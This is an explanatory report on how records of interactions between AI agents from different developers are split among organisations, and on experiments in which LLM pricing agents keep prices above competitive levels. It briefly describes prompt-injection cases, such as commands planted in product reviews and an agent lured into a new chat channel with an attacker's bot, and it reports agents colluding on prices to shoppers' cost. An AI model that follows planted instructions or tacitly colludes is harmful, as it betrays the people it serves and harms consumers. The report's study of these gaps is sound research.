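# What no single AI developer can see when agents from different companies interact

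## What happens when agents from different companies interact, and who keeps which records?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model plans a step towards a goal, the software carries it out (for example, by sending a message, changing a price or running a program), and the result goes back into the model as input for the next step. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies sell models that can work this way, and agents built on different companies' models have begun to interact on marketplaces, in shared code and in customer-service chats. Each company can keep records of its own model's inputs and outputs, but it does not ordinarily receive the others' records. The records of an interaction are therefore split among several organisations, and some of what happened is not recorded at all.

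Who holds which records depends on four roles. The developer trains the model and usually serves it to customers. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts an agent to work and is responsible for what it does. The host is the cloud or service that runs the model, and it may belong to neither the developer nor the deployer. The platform is where agents meet, such as a marketplace or a code repository. One company can fill several of these roles, and other firms may also be involved, since some suppliers sell ready-made agents built on another company's model.

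### A marketplace with three agents

Suppose two shops sell the same coffee grinder on an online marketplace. The first seller's pricing agent runs on a model from developer A, and the second seller's runs on a model from developer B. Each seller has told its agent to maximize profit. A shopper has told a buying agent, which runs on a model from developer C, to find a grinder for under $100. The sellers and the shopper are the deployers, and the marketplace is the platform. For now, suppose each developer runs its model on its own servers, so there is no separate host.

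Parts of this already exist. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of the subject. Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared it for Australia's industry department and published it in August. Its examples include pricing systems that large retailers run on Amazon's marketplace, which adjust to competitors' live prices many times a day, and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which has let Australian cardholders have an agent complete a purchase since January 2026. But Reid and colleagues also talked to a selection of firms and found that hardly any were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Walmart's negotiating agents, for instance, still bargained with human suppliers. These conversations are weaker evidence about shoppers, who can start using an agent without a risk department's approval.

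### Four ways in which one agent affects another

The simplest interaction is a direct message. The shopper's agent writes to the first seller's agent, asks for a discount and delivery by Friday, and gets an answer. Even this can go wrong without either agent malfunctioning, because the two sides may understand a word like "deadline" or "authorised" differently. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 halfway through a negotiation to correct it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit, and nothing in the exchange would have alerted the seller's agent.

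Messages also travel through intermediaries. The shopper's agent might hand the product comparison to a specialist agent from another company, which in turn calls a third. Anita Srinivasan, a law student at Berkeley who wrote about liability for such chains in June 2026, observes that the coordinating agent picks its helpers while it runs. No human chose that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Hostile instructions can travel the same way. Someone might plant a command in a product review, which the comparison agent then copies into the summary it sends to the shopper's agent. Planting commands in text that a model will read is called prompt injection. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 such attempts within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the count doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

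Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages, by changing something they both use. The first seller's agent raises its price from $89 to $95. The second seller's agent reads the new price off the listing and follows, and after enough rounds both may settle well above the competitive price. The best field evidence for this predates language-model agents. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms that had no way to communicate with each other, margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36%, according to research by Assad and colleagues that Reid and colleagues summarise.

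Finally, a large number of agents may react alike to the same signal. If the marketplace had ten thousand buying agents instead of one, a seller might cut its price by a dollar and have thousands of agents switch to it within minutes. When the seller raised its price to cope with the demand, they would all move to the next-cheapest shop. Unlike the two pricing agents, which responded to each other's moves, the buying agents need not respond to one another at all, because the disturbance comes from their combined actions. It becomes more likely when many of them run on the same model. This problem is a forecast, since Reid and colleagues offer no observed case with language-model agents, only the precedent of the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading contributed to a fall that briefly erased about $1 trillion from American share values.

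### Who sets the rules where agents meet

Whether anybody can demand records of all this depends on who governs the meeting place. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum of common governance that binds any two of the agents:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent in the system and can decide what all of them log.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations send agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, which the participants negotiate among themselves or a mediating party lays down. Each organisation governs only its own agents.
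- **Open environments.** No central authority exists. A deployer may be unable to establish whom the other agent works for, or whether it is dealing with an AI agent at all.

The coffee grinder example belongs to the federated tier. The marketplace writes the terms and could in principle require sellers to keep a shared log or report incidents. But an agent can leave that tier without its deployer noticing. If the first seller's agent sends the shopper's agent a link and they continue elsewhere, the marketplace's rules no longer apply and its records stop. Researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated a hostile version of this. They used a prompt injection to make an agent open a new chat connection, through which it then took messages from a bot the attacker controlled.

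These tiers follow the boundaries between deployers, which differ from the boundaries between developers. A single company may run one agent on developer A's model and another on developer B's. This is singular governance, and the company can collect both agents' histories, but each developer has at most the history of the agent running on its own model. Conversely, two rival sellers may both be customers of developer A.

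### What each party records

The table gives the best case, in which everybody in the example logs whatever passes through their hands.

| Party | What it can record | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | What went into and came out of its model for the first seller's agent, including the rival's prices as the agent read them | The second seller's instructions, and everything B's and C's models produced, except what reached the first seller's agent |
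| Developer B | The same for the second seller's agent | The first seller's instructions, and everything A's and C's models produced, except what reached the second seller's agent |
| Developer C | The shopper's request, the offers that the agent read, and its choice | The reasons behind either price, and the choices of buying agents on other models |
| Each seller | Its instructions to its agent, its costs, the agent's actions, its own orders | The rival's instructions and costs, and which model the rival uses |
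| The shopper | The request, the receipt, and whatever history the agent software keeps | What lay behind the offers, and possibly which helper agents took part |
| The host, if a cloud company serves a model | Prompts and outputs that pass through its service | What agents did on models that run elsewhere |
| The marketplace | Price changes, orders and on-site messages, with times and accounts | The instructions and model outputs behind a price, and often whether an agent or a person set it |

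Because the loop feeds every result back into the model, developer A's log includes the second seller's prices at the moments when the first seller's agent looked them up. Developer A has no record of how the second seller arrived at those prices. The marketplace has a complete record of prices and sales, but not the reasons behind them.

In practice, records are less complete than those in the table, including the developers' own. Srinivasan describes exchanges between agents as typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct afterwards. Where logs do exist, Reid and colleagues write that each organisation's logging and monitoring stays within that organisation and is not combined with anyone else's by default. Separate logs would miss joint effects even if every one of them were complete.

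### Holes in a developer's own log

Developers delete ordinary traffic quickly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, unless it needs to keep them longer to comply with the law or prevent harm. Anthropic's pages differ slightly. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic deletes what business customers send and receive through its API (the interface by which their software calls the model) within 30 days. It keeps material flagged by its safety systems for up to two years, and the scores from those systems for up to seven years. Under the stricter default in *API and data retention*, part of its documentation for programmers, Anthropic stores no conversation content except what a particular feature needs and the traffic of its most capable models. Either way, an ordinary, unflagged request is kept for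 about a month at most. If the two sellers' prices rise slowly from spring to autumn, developer A will have deleted the spring records long before anyone asks about them.

Developers keep much more data from some products. When Anthropic runs the whole agent as a service, and not just the model, it keeps the transcripts until the customer deletes them. OpenAI also stores the working data of its hosted agents until it is deleted. Anthropic stores transcripts from certain workplace tools on users' own machines for six years by default. How long a developer keeps records therefore depends a good deal on which product the seller bought.

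Both companies offer approved business customers zero data retention, under which the developer does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated systems that sort traffic by potential harm, and may keep conversations that they flag.

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew this option for its new Mythos and Fable models and required 30 days of storage on every platform. Anthropic explained in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when somebody submits hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. "Covered Models" is Anthropic's term for models capable enough to need such treatment, and its *Covered Models* page lists additions as recent as November 2026. The rule caused difficulties for many customers, especially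 in regulated industries. In August OpenAI presented a different approach, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares the two policies. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), zero-retention customers keep their content on infrastructure they control, automated systems check it for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert.

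Anthropic has since announced a similar scheme in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The monitoring data can be stored in the customer's own cloud account, and the alerts go to the customer's staff. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal business applications. If both schemes spread, more history will survive than under plain zero retention, but the customers will hold it. In the marketplace example, each seller would store about a month of its own agent's traffic. Neither AI company describes comparing one customer's records with another's, which is what checking the two sellers' prices would require.

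When a customer uses Claude, Anthropic's model, through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages, the cloud company processes the data, and any data retained stays in that company's environment. But Amazon and Google also offer versions that Anthropic operates, and for those, as for Claude in Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic is the processor. Two sellers could therefore buy the same model from the same cloud company and have their logs held by different companies. OpenAI also warns that data an agent sends to an outside service falls under that service's retention policy, so if a seller's agent consults a price-tracking tool, the tool's operator decides how long to keep its copy of the query.

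The largest gap in developers' records comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. When someone runs such a model on a private machine, the developer receives no data and has no log of its use. If the second seller runs only the agent software on their own computer, that software may still send every prompt to a commercial model, whose developer can log the traffic. But if the model itself runs on the seller's computer, developer B has no record of the grinder's price and may never learn that the seller exists.

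## Why can one developer's logs not show the effect of an interaction?

Suppose, in the coffee grinder example, that a month is divided into 1,000 intervals of about 43 minutes. The first seller's agent runs on developer A's model and the second seller's on developer B's. Each agent raises its seller's price in 100 intervals. If only one seller raises the price in an interval, shoppers buy from the other and lose nothing. If both raise it, shoppers pay more. Shoppers could therefore lose in anywhere from 0 to 100 intervals, depending on how many of the two agents' increases coincide.

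The two counts don't determine how many rises coincide. Each agent raises its price in a tenth of the intervals, so if they act independently, both do so in about a hundredth of them, or about 10 intervals. If they always raise their prices together, all 100 rises coincide, and if each raises its price only when the other doesn't, none do. Each developer counts 100 rises in all three cases.

| How the agents behave | Both raise | Only A's raises | Only B's raises | Neither raises |
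|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| Independently | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
| Always together | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

The marginal distributions (how often each agent does something) limit the joint distribution (how often each combination occurs) but don't determine it. The number of shared intervals can't be larger than the smaller of the two totals, or smaller than the amount by which the totals together exceed 1,000. With totals of 100 and 100, any number from 0 to 100 is possible. If each agent had raised its price in 600 intervals, at least 200 of the rises would have had to coincide. Totals are therefore least informative about rare behaviour, and much of what worries developers is rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through Claude, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

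A and B would have to compare the intervals in which the rises occurred. Exchanging monthly totals would not help, because both would then know only "100 and 100", which is the information the table starts from.

With a third seller, comparing records two at a time can also fail. Suppose three agents each raise their price in half of 1,000 intervals, and any two of them do so together in exactly a quarter, as independent agents would. Shoppers lose only when all three raise their prices. If the agents are independent, that happens in 125 intervals. But the same figures fit a month in which it never happens, because in every interval either exactly two agents raise their price or none does. They also fit a month in which it happens 250 times, because in every interval either exactly one agent raises its price or all three do. In both cases, the four possible combinations are equally common.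 Real agents would rarely produce such contrived patterns, but three developers who compared records only in pairs could still conclude that the agents were acting independently and estimate 125 harmful intervals when there were none, or 250.

### When the log contains more than a count

A real log records what the agent read as well as what it did, which the argument so far has left out. If the first seller's agent checks the rival's price before each decision, developer A can use its own log alone to count the intervals in which both prices rose. If A never does this, it has the data but has not examined them.

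Suppose A does look, and finds 90 shared rises instead of the 10 expected if the agents set prices independently. A still doesn't know why the prices rose together. B's agent may be following A's. The wholesale price of grinders may have gone up, giving both sellers the same reason to charge more. Or both sellers may have hired the same consultant, who gave them the same instructions. The order of the price changes helps a little, since a rival that always moves a few minutes later seems more likely to be following than reacting to the same costs. But A has B's price only for the moments when A's agent looked it up, so even the order may be uncertain.

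A could also run an experiment. With the first seller's permission, the agent could hold its price down in randomly chosen intervals, and A could compare what the rival did in those intervals with what it did in the rest. Wholesale costs can't explain a consistent difference between intervals that A picked at random, so the difference would be the rival's response to A's price. A single developer can therefore sometimes measure an interaction effect, but A still would not learn why the rival responds. The second seller may have told its agent to match prices, or the agent may have started matching them on its own because of how B trained the model. B's training is the obvious thing to correct only in the second case.

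A developer's log can also record a harm without showing its cause. Developer C's log records what the shopper paid for the grinder, and it also records the price increase if the buying agent looked up last month's price. But C can't tell from that log whether the price rose for an ordinary reason or because two pricing agents had learned not to undercut each other.

Many logs don't record the outcome. For its study of agents, Anthropic used traffic from its API, which covers thousands of customers, and from Claude Code, its own programming agent. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. In the API traffic, it couldn't reliably link separate requests into one agent's session, so it analysed each tool call (one use of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message) in isolation. It couldn't determine whether anyone executed the financial trades that Claude ordered, and it believed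 that many apparent thefts of data were tests. Developer A is much better off, because it has an orderly, month-long record of one seller's agent. Random sampling reduces the chance of finding a match even further. A developer that analyses one call in 100 will have both halves of about one matching pair in 10,000.

One group of API calls in the study came from agents that traded cryptocurrency autonomously for profit. Claude, looking at individual calls, scored the group 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. The risk score may be a fair estimate of what one bad trade would cost, but it can't include the effect of other people's agents placing the same trade in the same minute.

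### What the German petrol data could and could not establish

The German petrol station research from the previous section is a useful test because the researchers had no logs from any software company and didn't know which stations used pricing software. They had only the prices of individual stations over time, which Germany makes public under a transparency law. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, describe the workaround in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). The researchers looked for sudden changes in four pricing habits, including the number of price changes per day and the speed of reaction to rivals. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of the four changed within four weeks of each other, and about 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, around the time the software went on sale widely, which makes the classification more believable.

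Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. A software company with a single customer in a two-station town could therefore examine that customer's margins closely and find no increase, because the increase depends on both stations using the software.

The researchers also found a hint about the mechanism in the timing of price changes. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but their response to price rises didn't change. A station that expects rivals to match every cut at once has little reason to cut. A good joint record of outcomes can therefore give an outsider some evidence about why two things happened together.

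But no one could tell from the prices which software each station used. Rival stations might have bought the same product, which could have used data from both to coordinate their prices. Or they might have bought different products that separately learned to avoid price wars. Clark and Ershov point out that these possibilities call for different policies, and they suggest that competition authorities carry out a census of the software. Each software company presumably has a list of its own customers, which would help explain the effect seen in the public price data.

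### Direct exchanges and indirect ones

How much a developer misses depends on how one agent affects another. When the shopper's agent haggles with a seller's agent, each message is an output for one model and an input for the other, so both developers can log the whole conversation. If the seller's agent claims to have two grinders left when the seller has two hundred, developer C's logs contain the false claim. C doesn't have the seller's stock records or the instructions given to the seller's agent, so it can't tell whether the claim is false, or whether a false claim was a lie or a mistake. Still, C can examine the full conversation, so the claim that one developer's logs can't show an interaction is weak for direct exchanges between two agents.

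One developer's logs show even less of an interaction when the work passes through several agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that produces a financial analysis by sending one agent to find news and company filings, a second to extract the figures and a third to run the calculations. No single agent in the group could do the whole job. If each helper ran on a different company's model, each of those companies would have a log of one routine task. Only the coordinating agent's developer would have a log of the combined results, and even that log would lack whatever the helpers did between receiving the task and returning the result. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, are mainly concerned with much larger networks of agents than exist today, in which they think general intelligence might emerge from the group before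 any one system has it, but the division of labour in their example doesn't require such a network.

One developer's logs are least likely to show the effect of an interaction when agents affect each other through prices or other shared conditions. There may be no message for either developer to read, and the effect may depend on sellers that neither agent looked up.

When many agents respond to the same signal, one developer's logs show only part of the effect. Suppose 4,000 of the marketplace's 10,000 buying agents run on A's model, and all 4,000 switch from one shop to another within a minute. Anyone who checked A's logs would easily notice the switches, but A can't work out the total. The other 6,000 agents may have made the same switch, stayed where they were, or gone the opposite way and cancelled most of the disturbance. A therefore can't tell from its own logs whether this is the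 start of something like the 2010 Flash Crash or just a busy minute.

### How many interactions fall within one company's records

If nearly all interactions were between agents on the same model, the problem would be small. No public source gives the real proportions, but a simple calculation indicates what they depend on. As a hypothetical example, suppose four developers supply 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all agents, and agents meet at random.

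The chance that both agents in a pair run on the largest developer's model is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. For the other three developers, it is 9%, 4% and 1%. These add up to 30%, so the remaining 70% of pairs include two developers' models. For groups of three, the chances are 6.4%, 2.7%, 0.8% and 0.1%, which add up to 10%, so 90% of groups include more than one developer's model.

The largest developer has logs of at least one side of many more interactions than it has in full. The chance that neither agent in a pair runs on its model is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so it has at least one side of 64% of pairs. As groups grow, the share of interactions with at least one side in its logs rises, and the share it has in full falls.

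| | Groups of 2 | Groups of 3 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one developer involved | 70% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Every agent on the largest developer's model | 16% | 6.4% | 0.01% |
| At least one agent on the largest developer's model | 64% | 78.4% | 99.4% |

When ten agents in a market affect one another, the largest developer almost always has logs from at least one of them but almost never from all ten. The smallest of the four developers, with a 10% share, has logs from both agents in 1% of pairs and from at least one agent in 19%.

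Agents don't meet at random. A company that buys all its agents from one developer and mostly has them work with each other will produce many interactions on a single model. If half of all interactions were of this kind, distributed according to the developers' shares, and the other half were random, only 35% of pairs would span developers. The largest developer would then have both sides of 28% of pairs and at least one side of 52%. But if shoppers favoured one developer's agents and sellers another's, most purchases would span developers. If no agent ever met another on the same model, the largest developer would have one side of 80% of pairs and would never have both.

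There are reasons to expect clustering of the first kind at present. Few firms seem to be deliberately connecting agents to each other (see the previous section), and nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, where agents often work within one company's code. If shopping agents spread faster than corporate ones, the share of mixed pairs could rise quickly. No developer can work out this share from its own records. Reid and colleagues expect many organisations to rely on the same few commercial models, but they note that a deployer can't see which model the other side uses unless the rules of the shared environment require disclosure.

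The percentages above also assume that a developer keeps a log of every agent on its model. Zero data retention, cloud hosts and privately run open-weight models all reduce what it keeps. If a quarter of the largest developer's agents left nothing in its logs, its effective share would fall from 40% to 30%. It would then have logs of both sides of 9% of pairs and at least one side of 51%. Even when it had both sides, it would still have to recognise that two customers' accounts belonged to the same interaction, which is difficult because it can't always tell which requests came from the same agent.

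A developer can only extrapolate about interactions that it misses entirely. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a spying operation that used Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used, so it could say only that the case probably reflected how other advanced models behave.

These percentages don't measure how often harm occurs. Two agents from different developers may behave exactly like two agents running on the same model, and it would take experiments to find out how often mixing models changes the result.

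### A successful test with no overall gain

Software companies often release an update to a small fraction of users first and compare their results with everyone else's. This works badly when one user gains because somebody outside the comparison loses.

Suppose developer A gives an improved model to 100 sellers' agents on the marketplace. The new model is better at winning customers, so each of these agents earns $2 a day more than before, all of it taken from sellers who use developer B's model. A's other agents earn the same as before. When A compares the two groups, it finds a gain of $2 per agent, or $200 a day in total, and nothing in its logs shows the matching loss. The sellers on B's model lose $200 a day, so the marketplace as a whole gains nothing. If that loss is spread evenly over 400 sellers, each loses 50 cents a day, which B would struggle to distinguish from normal variation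 in earnings.

A's measurement is accurate for the 100 agents, but it doesn't measure the value that the update adds to the market. The comparison could measure that value only if changing one agent left everyone else's earnings unchanged. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference.

If the $200 had come from 100 of A's own agents that still ran the old model, comparing those agents with the updated ones would have shown a gap of $4, which is even more misleading. But A could have added up the earnings of all its agents and found that the total hadn't changed. A can't do this when B's customers lose the money, because A's logs don't include their earnings.

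B may then respond with an update that wins the customers back. It tests the update on some of its own sellers and also measures a gain of $2. Once both updates have reached everyone, each seller is back where it started. If the new models cost 30 cents a day more to run, each seller is 30 cents a day worse off, even though both developers ran honest tests that showed a gain.

A small test can also miss a harm. In a German town with two or three petrol stations, a trial at one of them would have found no effect on margins, so a regulator relying on that trial would have had no reason to object to a full release.

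The usual remedy is to change the unit of comparison. A could update its model for every seller using it in some product categories and for none in others, then compare the earnings of all sellers, including B's customers, across the two sets of categories. A would not need B's logs for this. The marketplace already has every seller's sales figures, though not their costs. So although A's logs are insufficient, the missing data need not come from another AI developer.

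### Two gaps in the Gradient Institute's survey

Reid and colleagues name two recurring difficulties. A "population-scale monitoring gap" exists when an organisation can see everything its own agents do but can't observe the wider pattern they may be part of. The two sellers have this problem when each has a complete list of its own 100 price rises but neither knows how many coincided. A "broken attribution chain" exists when agents from different organisations have interacted and nobody can join the records needed to reconstruct what happened. Somebody who has noticed the 90 shared rises and wants to know who started them faces this second problem.

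Reid and colleagues attribute both gaps to what they call cross-organisational opacity. Organisations keep separate logs, and one can't inspect how another has designed and configured its agent or what state the agent is in. In the survey's example, a hostile instruction spreads from agent to agent. One company notices an unexpected request to an outside service, another finds that its agent has followed a strange account, and a third gets an oddly worded message. Each company sees only a small anomaly that hardly justifies an investigation, so the monitoring gap delays the alarm. Once somebody raises it, the broken chain prevents them from following the instruction back to its source.

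The survey is about deployers, who have somewhat different information from developers. If both sellers are customers of developer A, A may have both agents' histories, while each seller has only its own. A developer could therefore close part of the monitoring gap for interactions between its own customers, which no deployer could do alone. But the developer usually knows less than the seller about what followed. It may have only an isolated request to change a price, without the seller's data on orders and costs.

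The gaps also need different remedies. Someone may be able to notice a pattern just by combining times and prices, without knowing who was behind each agent. Reid and colleagues suggest that the operator of a shared environment watch for synchronised price moves among supposedly independent participants. Attribution requires much more: an identity for each agent that the other parties can verify, and logs that they can trust and connect. In open environments, no operator stands between the agents, so it is unclear who would do even the monitoring. A developer there might have a record of its own share of the interactions, but a complete record may not exist.

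Sometimes even a complete record would not identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues divide failures of attribution within a system of agents into three kinds. The record may be incomplete. It may be complete but too complex for investigators to find the decisive step. Or there may be no decisive step, because many individually reasonable actions produced the harm together, which they call diffuse causation. Better records and better analysis help with the first two. In the third, they write, investigators can attribute the outcome only to the participating agents as a group. If each pricing agent raised its price for a sensible reason, and shoppers lost only because the rises coincided, the combined logs of A and B would show what happened but contain no faulty decision for either developer to correct. Intervening in the marketplace would be more promising, for instance by adding a delay between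 an agent's decision to change a price and the change itself.

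## What have experiments found when different models interact?

In a laboratory market, one researcher runs every agent and has all the records that developers, sellers and marketplaces would otherwise hold separately. Researchers can therefore test directly whether agents built on different companies' models behave differently together than copies of one model do. Most experiments so far test for algorithmic collusion, in which pricing algorithms keep prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to. This can happen without the agents exchanging messages or agreeing on anything, as long as each one avoids cutting its price because it predicts that the others would cut theirs too.

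Researchers compare the resulting prices with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller could earn more by changing its own price while the others kept theirs (a Nash equilibrium). The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the shops would charge. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four sellers, each of whom makes a unit for 1.00 in an imaginary currency. The competitive price is 1.33, at which each seller earns 0.08 per round, and the monopoly price is 2.05, at which each earns 0.20. But a seller who drops to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves them with 0.08 each, so high prices last only if the sellers don't undercut one another.

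### What copies of one model do

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) began this line of research. In its experiment, two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each agent was told simply to maximize long-run profit and was given past prices, its own past sales, and its own notes from the previous round. It had no information about how demand worked or whether its rival was a computer. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

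In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with a much newer model, GPT-5.2. The two sellers charged an average price of 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Based on the reported profits, they captured about 43% of the extra profit a monopoly would have brought.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version reminded the GPT-4 agent not to undermine profitability, and another mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Pairs of agents with the profit reminder charged considerably more. When Fish and colleagues set one version against the other, the agent with the profit reminder charged more than its rival but less than it had against its own copy, and the rival earned more. So testing each agent against its own copy doesn't show which will earn more when the two meet, even if both run on the same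 model.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied other features of the sellers, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. Patient agents had instructions to maximize long-term profit, while short-sighted ones considered only immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
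| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One on a larger model, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ in the ways real sellers do. When they paired a patient agent with Q-learning, an older kind of program that finds profitable prices by trial and error, prices ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. But a difference in model size did little to weaken collusion. The larger model led with a high price and the smaller one followed, although they took much longer to settle than two equal agents did.

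Most of these differences come from the deployers, who choose each agent's goal and data, or from the number of competitors. They would change prices even if every seller bought its agent from the same developer, so an experiment that mixes developers has to hold goals, data and the number of competitors constant.

### Four developers' models in one market

Lee did this in September 2026 with the cheapest model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. All had the same instructions, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The four sellers either all used the same model, were split evenly between two models, or each used a different one. Lee ran each of the 11 possible line-ups 20 times for 200 rounds.

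The main score is the share of the extra monopoly profit that the sellers captured in the last 50 rounds:

score = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. Markets with only Claude sellers scored 0.79, those with only Gemini 0.72, those with only DeepSeek 0.24, and those with only GPT −0.15. GPT's score was negative because its sellers charged 2.62 on average, the highest price of any line-up, and so many customers stopped buying that the sellers earned less than they would have under competition.

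If a mixture simply averaged its members' tendencies, the first two columns of figures below would match.

| Sellers | Average of the single-model scores | Score when mixed | Runs that settled on stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 of 20 |
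| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

They don't match, but with only 20 runs per line-up, chance could have strongly affected the results. Over all runs, mixed markets scored 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that isn't statistically significant. After Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures, the main test found no significant effect in any of them. A second test found a barely significant effect in the market with all four models. Gemini and GPT together scored far below their average on the first day and far above it on the second.

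The evidence on stability is much stronger. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. OpenAI could have expected some of this, since GPT-only markets never settled. Google could not have learned it by testing Gemini alone, because Gemini-only markets settled in 19 of 20 runs. When GPT replaced two of the four sellers, only 1 of 20 runs settled.

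### Why the mixtures differ from the averages

Lee attributes much of the pattern to each model's opening price and when it stops adjusting. In every run, all Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all Claude sellers at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices fell over the first 30 rounds, when a Gemini seller whose rival had just undercut it lowered its own price about half the time. After that, both models almost stopped changing their prices, and Gemini responded to a new undercut only 22% of the time. The market price tended to stay where it was by then, which was higher in pairings that included Gemini because Gemini started so high.

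DeepSeek sellers gained the most from this. When they competed only against other DeepSeek sellers, they often undercut each other by a cent at a time, and half of their runs ended near the competitive price. In markets with two Gemini sellers, they settled at 1.79 on average, six cents below Gemini's 1.85. The DeepSeek sellers captured 87% of the extra monopoly profit per seller, compared with 59% for the Gemini sellers. Gemini kept the price up and DeepSeek earned more from it, a pattern economists know from human markets as price leadership. Lee points out that this would complicate assigning blame. The seller that gained most might never have led the price up, so an investigator who looked for the leader would find one that gained relatively little.

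But profits can also divide this way when both agents use the same developer's model. Fish and colleagues found the same split between two GPT-4 agents with different instructions, where the agent with the higher price earned less. When the models are different, the agents can differ without any deployer choosing it. Lee's sellers all had the same instructions, but their opening prices and how they retaliated varied by model.

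Lee's results also conflict with Keppo and colleagues' on how many sellers it takes to restore competition. In both experiments, four sellers on a DeepSeek model kept prices only 11% to 13% above the competitive level, but Lee's four Claude sellers kept them more than 40% above it. The markets aren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it would be unsafe to assume that the number of sellers that restores competition with one model will do so with another.

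### What each developer would have learned from its own tests

Suppose each company had tested only copies of its own model in Lee's market. The relevant measure for shoppers is consumer surplus, the value they get from their purchases beyond what they pay. Lee scales it so that 0 is the level under a monopoly and 1 is the level under competition.

Developers that tested only their own models would have misjudged how shoppers fare in some mixed markets. On a scale where 0 means shoppers do as well as under a monopoly and 1 means they do as well as under competition, four DeepSeek sellers scored 0.76, but the score fell to 0.32 when two of the four sellers used Gemini. DeepSeek would therefore have underestimated the harm to shoppers in that market. OpenAI would have overestimated it in a market shared with DeepSeek, since four GPT sellers scored −0.11 but two GPT and two DeepSeek sellers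 scored 0.91. Some of that benefit couldn't last, because in a few runs the sellers charged less than their costs.

Reading the agents' notes wouldn't have corrected these mistakes. Lee searched the notes for certain words and found some form of "collude" in 34% of those by DeepSeek agents, 23% of those by Gemini, 21% of those by Claude and 0.1% of those by GPT. A developer searching its logs for the word would have flagged DeepSeek most often, although DeepSeek's own markets were fairly competitive, and GPT almost never, although GPT's own markets had the highest prices. GPT's notes mostly contained a rule to stay near the rivals' prices. The notes can still affect behaviour. When Fish and colleagues inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into a GPT-4 agent's plans, the agent then set substantially higher prices.

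Despite these results, developers may be able to foresee some of what happens in a mixed market. Lee had no access to any developer's logs and paid to use all four models, which any of the four companies could also do. The fixed opening prices of Gemini and Claude would also have shown up in single-model tests, so someone who compared the models' behaviour, and not just their final scores, might have predicted some of the results. Lee's explanation hasn't yet been tested as a prediction, because it came after the results and rests partly on behaviour in the mixed markets. To be convincing, it would have to predict the price in a new mixture before anyone ran it.

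A developer that buys access to rival models still can't tell which of them its customers' agents meet, or what instructions those models have been given. In Lee's market, DeepSeek sellers charge an average of 1.79 when the other two sellers run on Gemini and 1.53 when they run on Claude, so DeepSeek's developer would need to know which model the other sellers use.

### An experiment in which mixing made little difference

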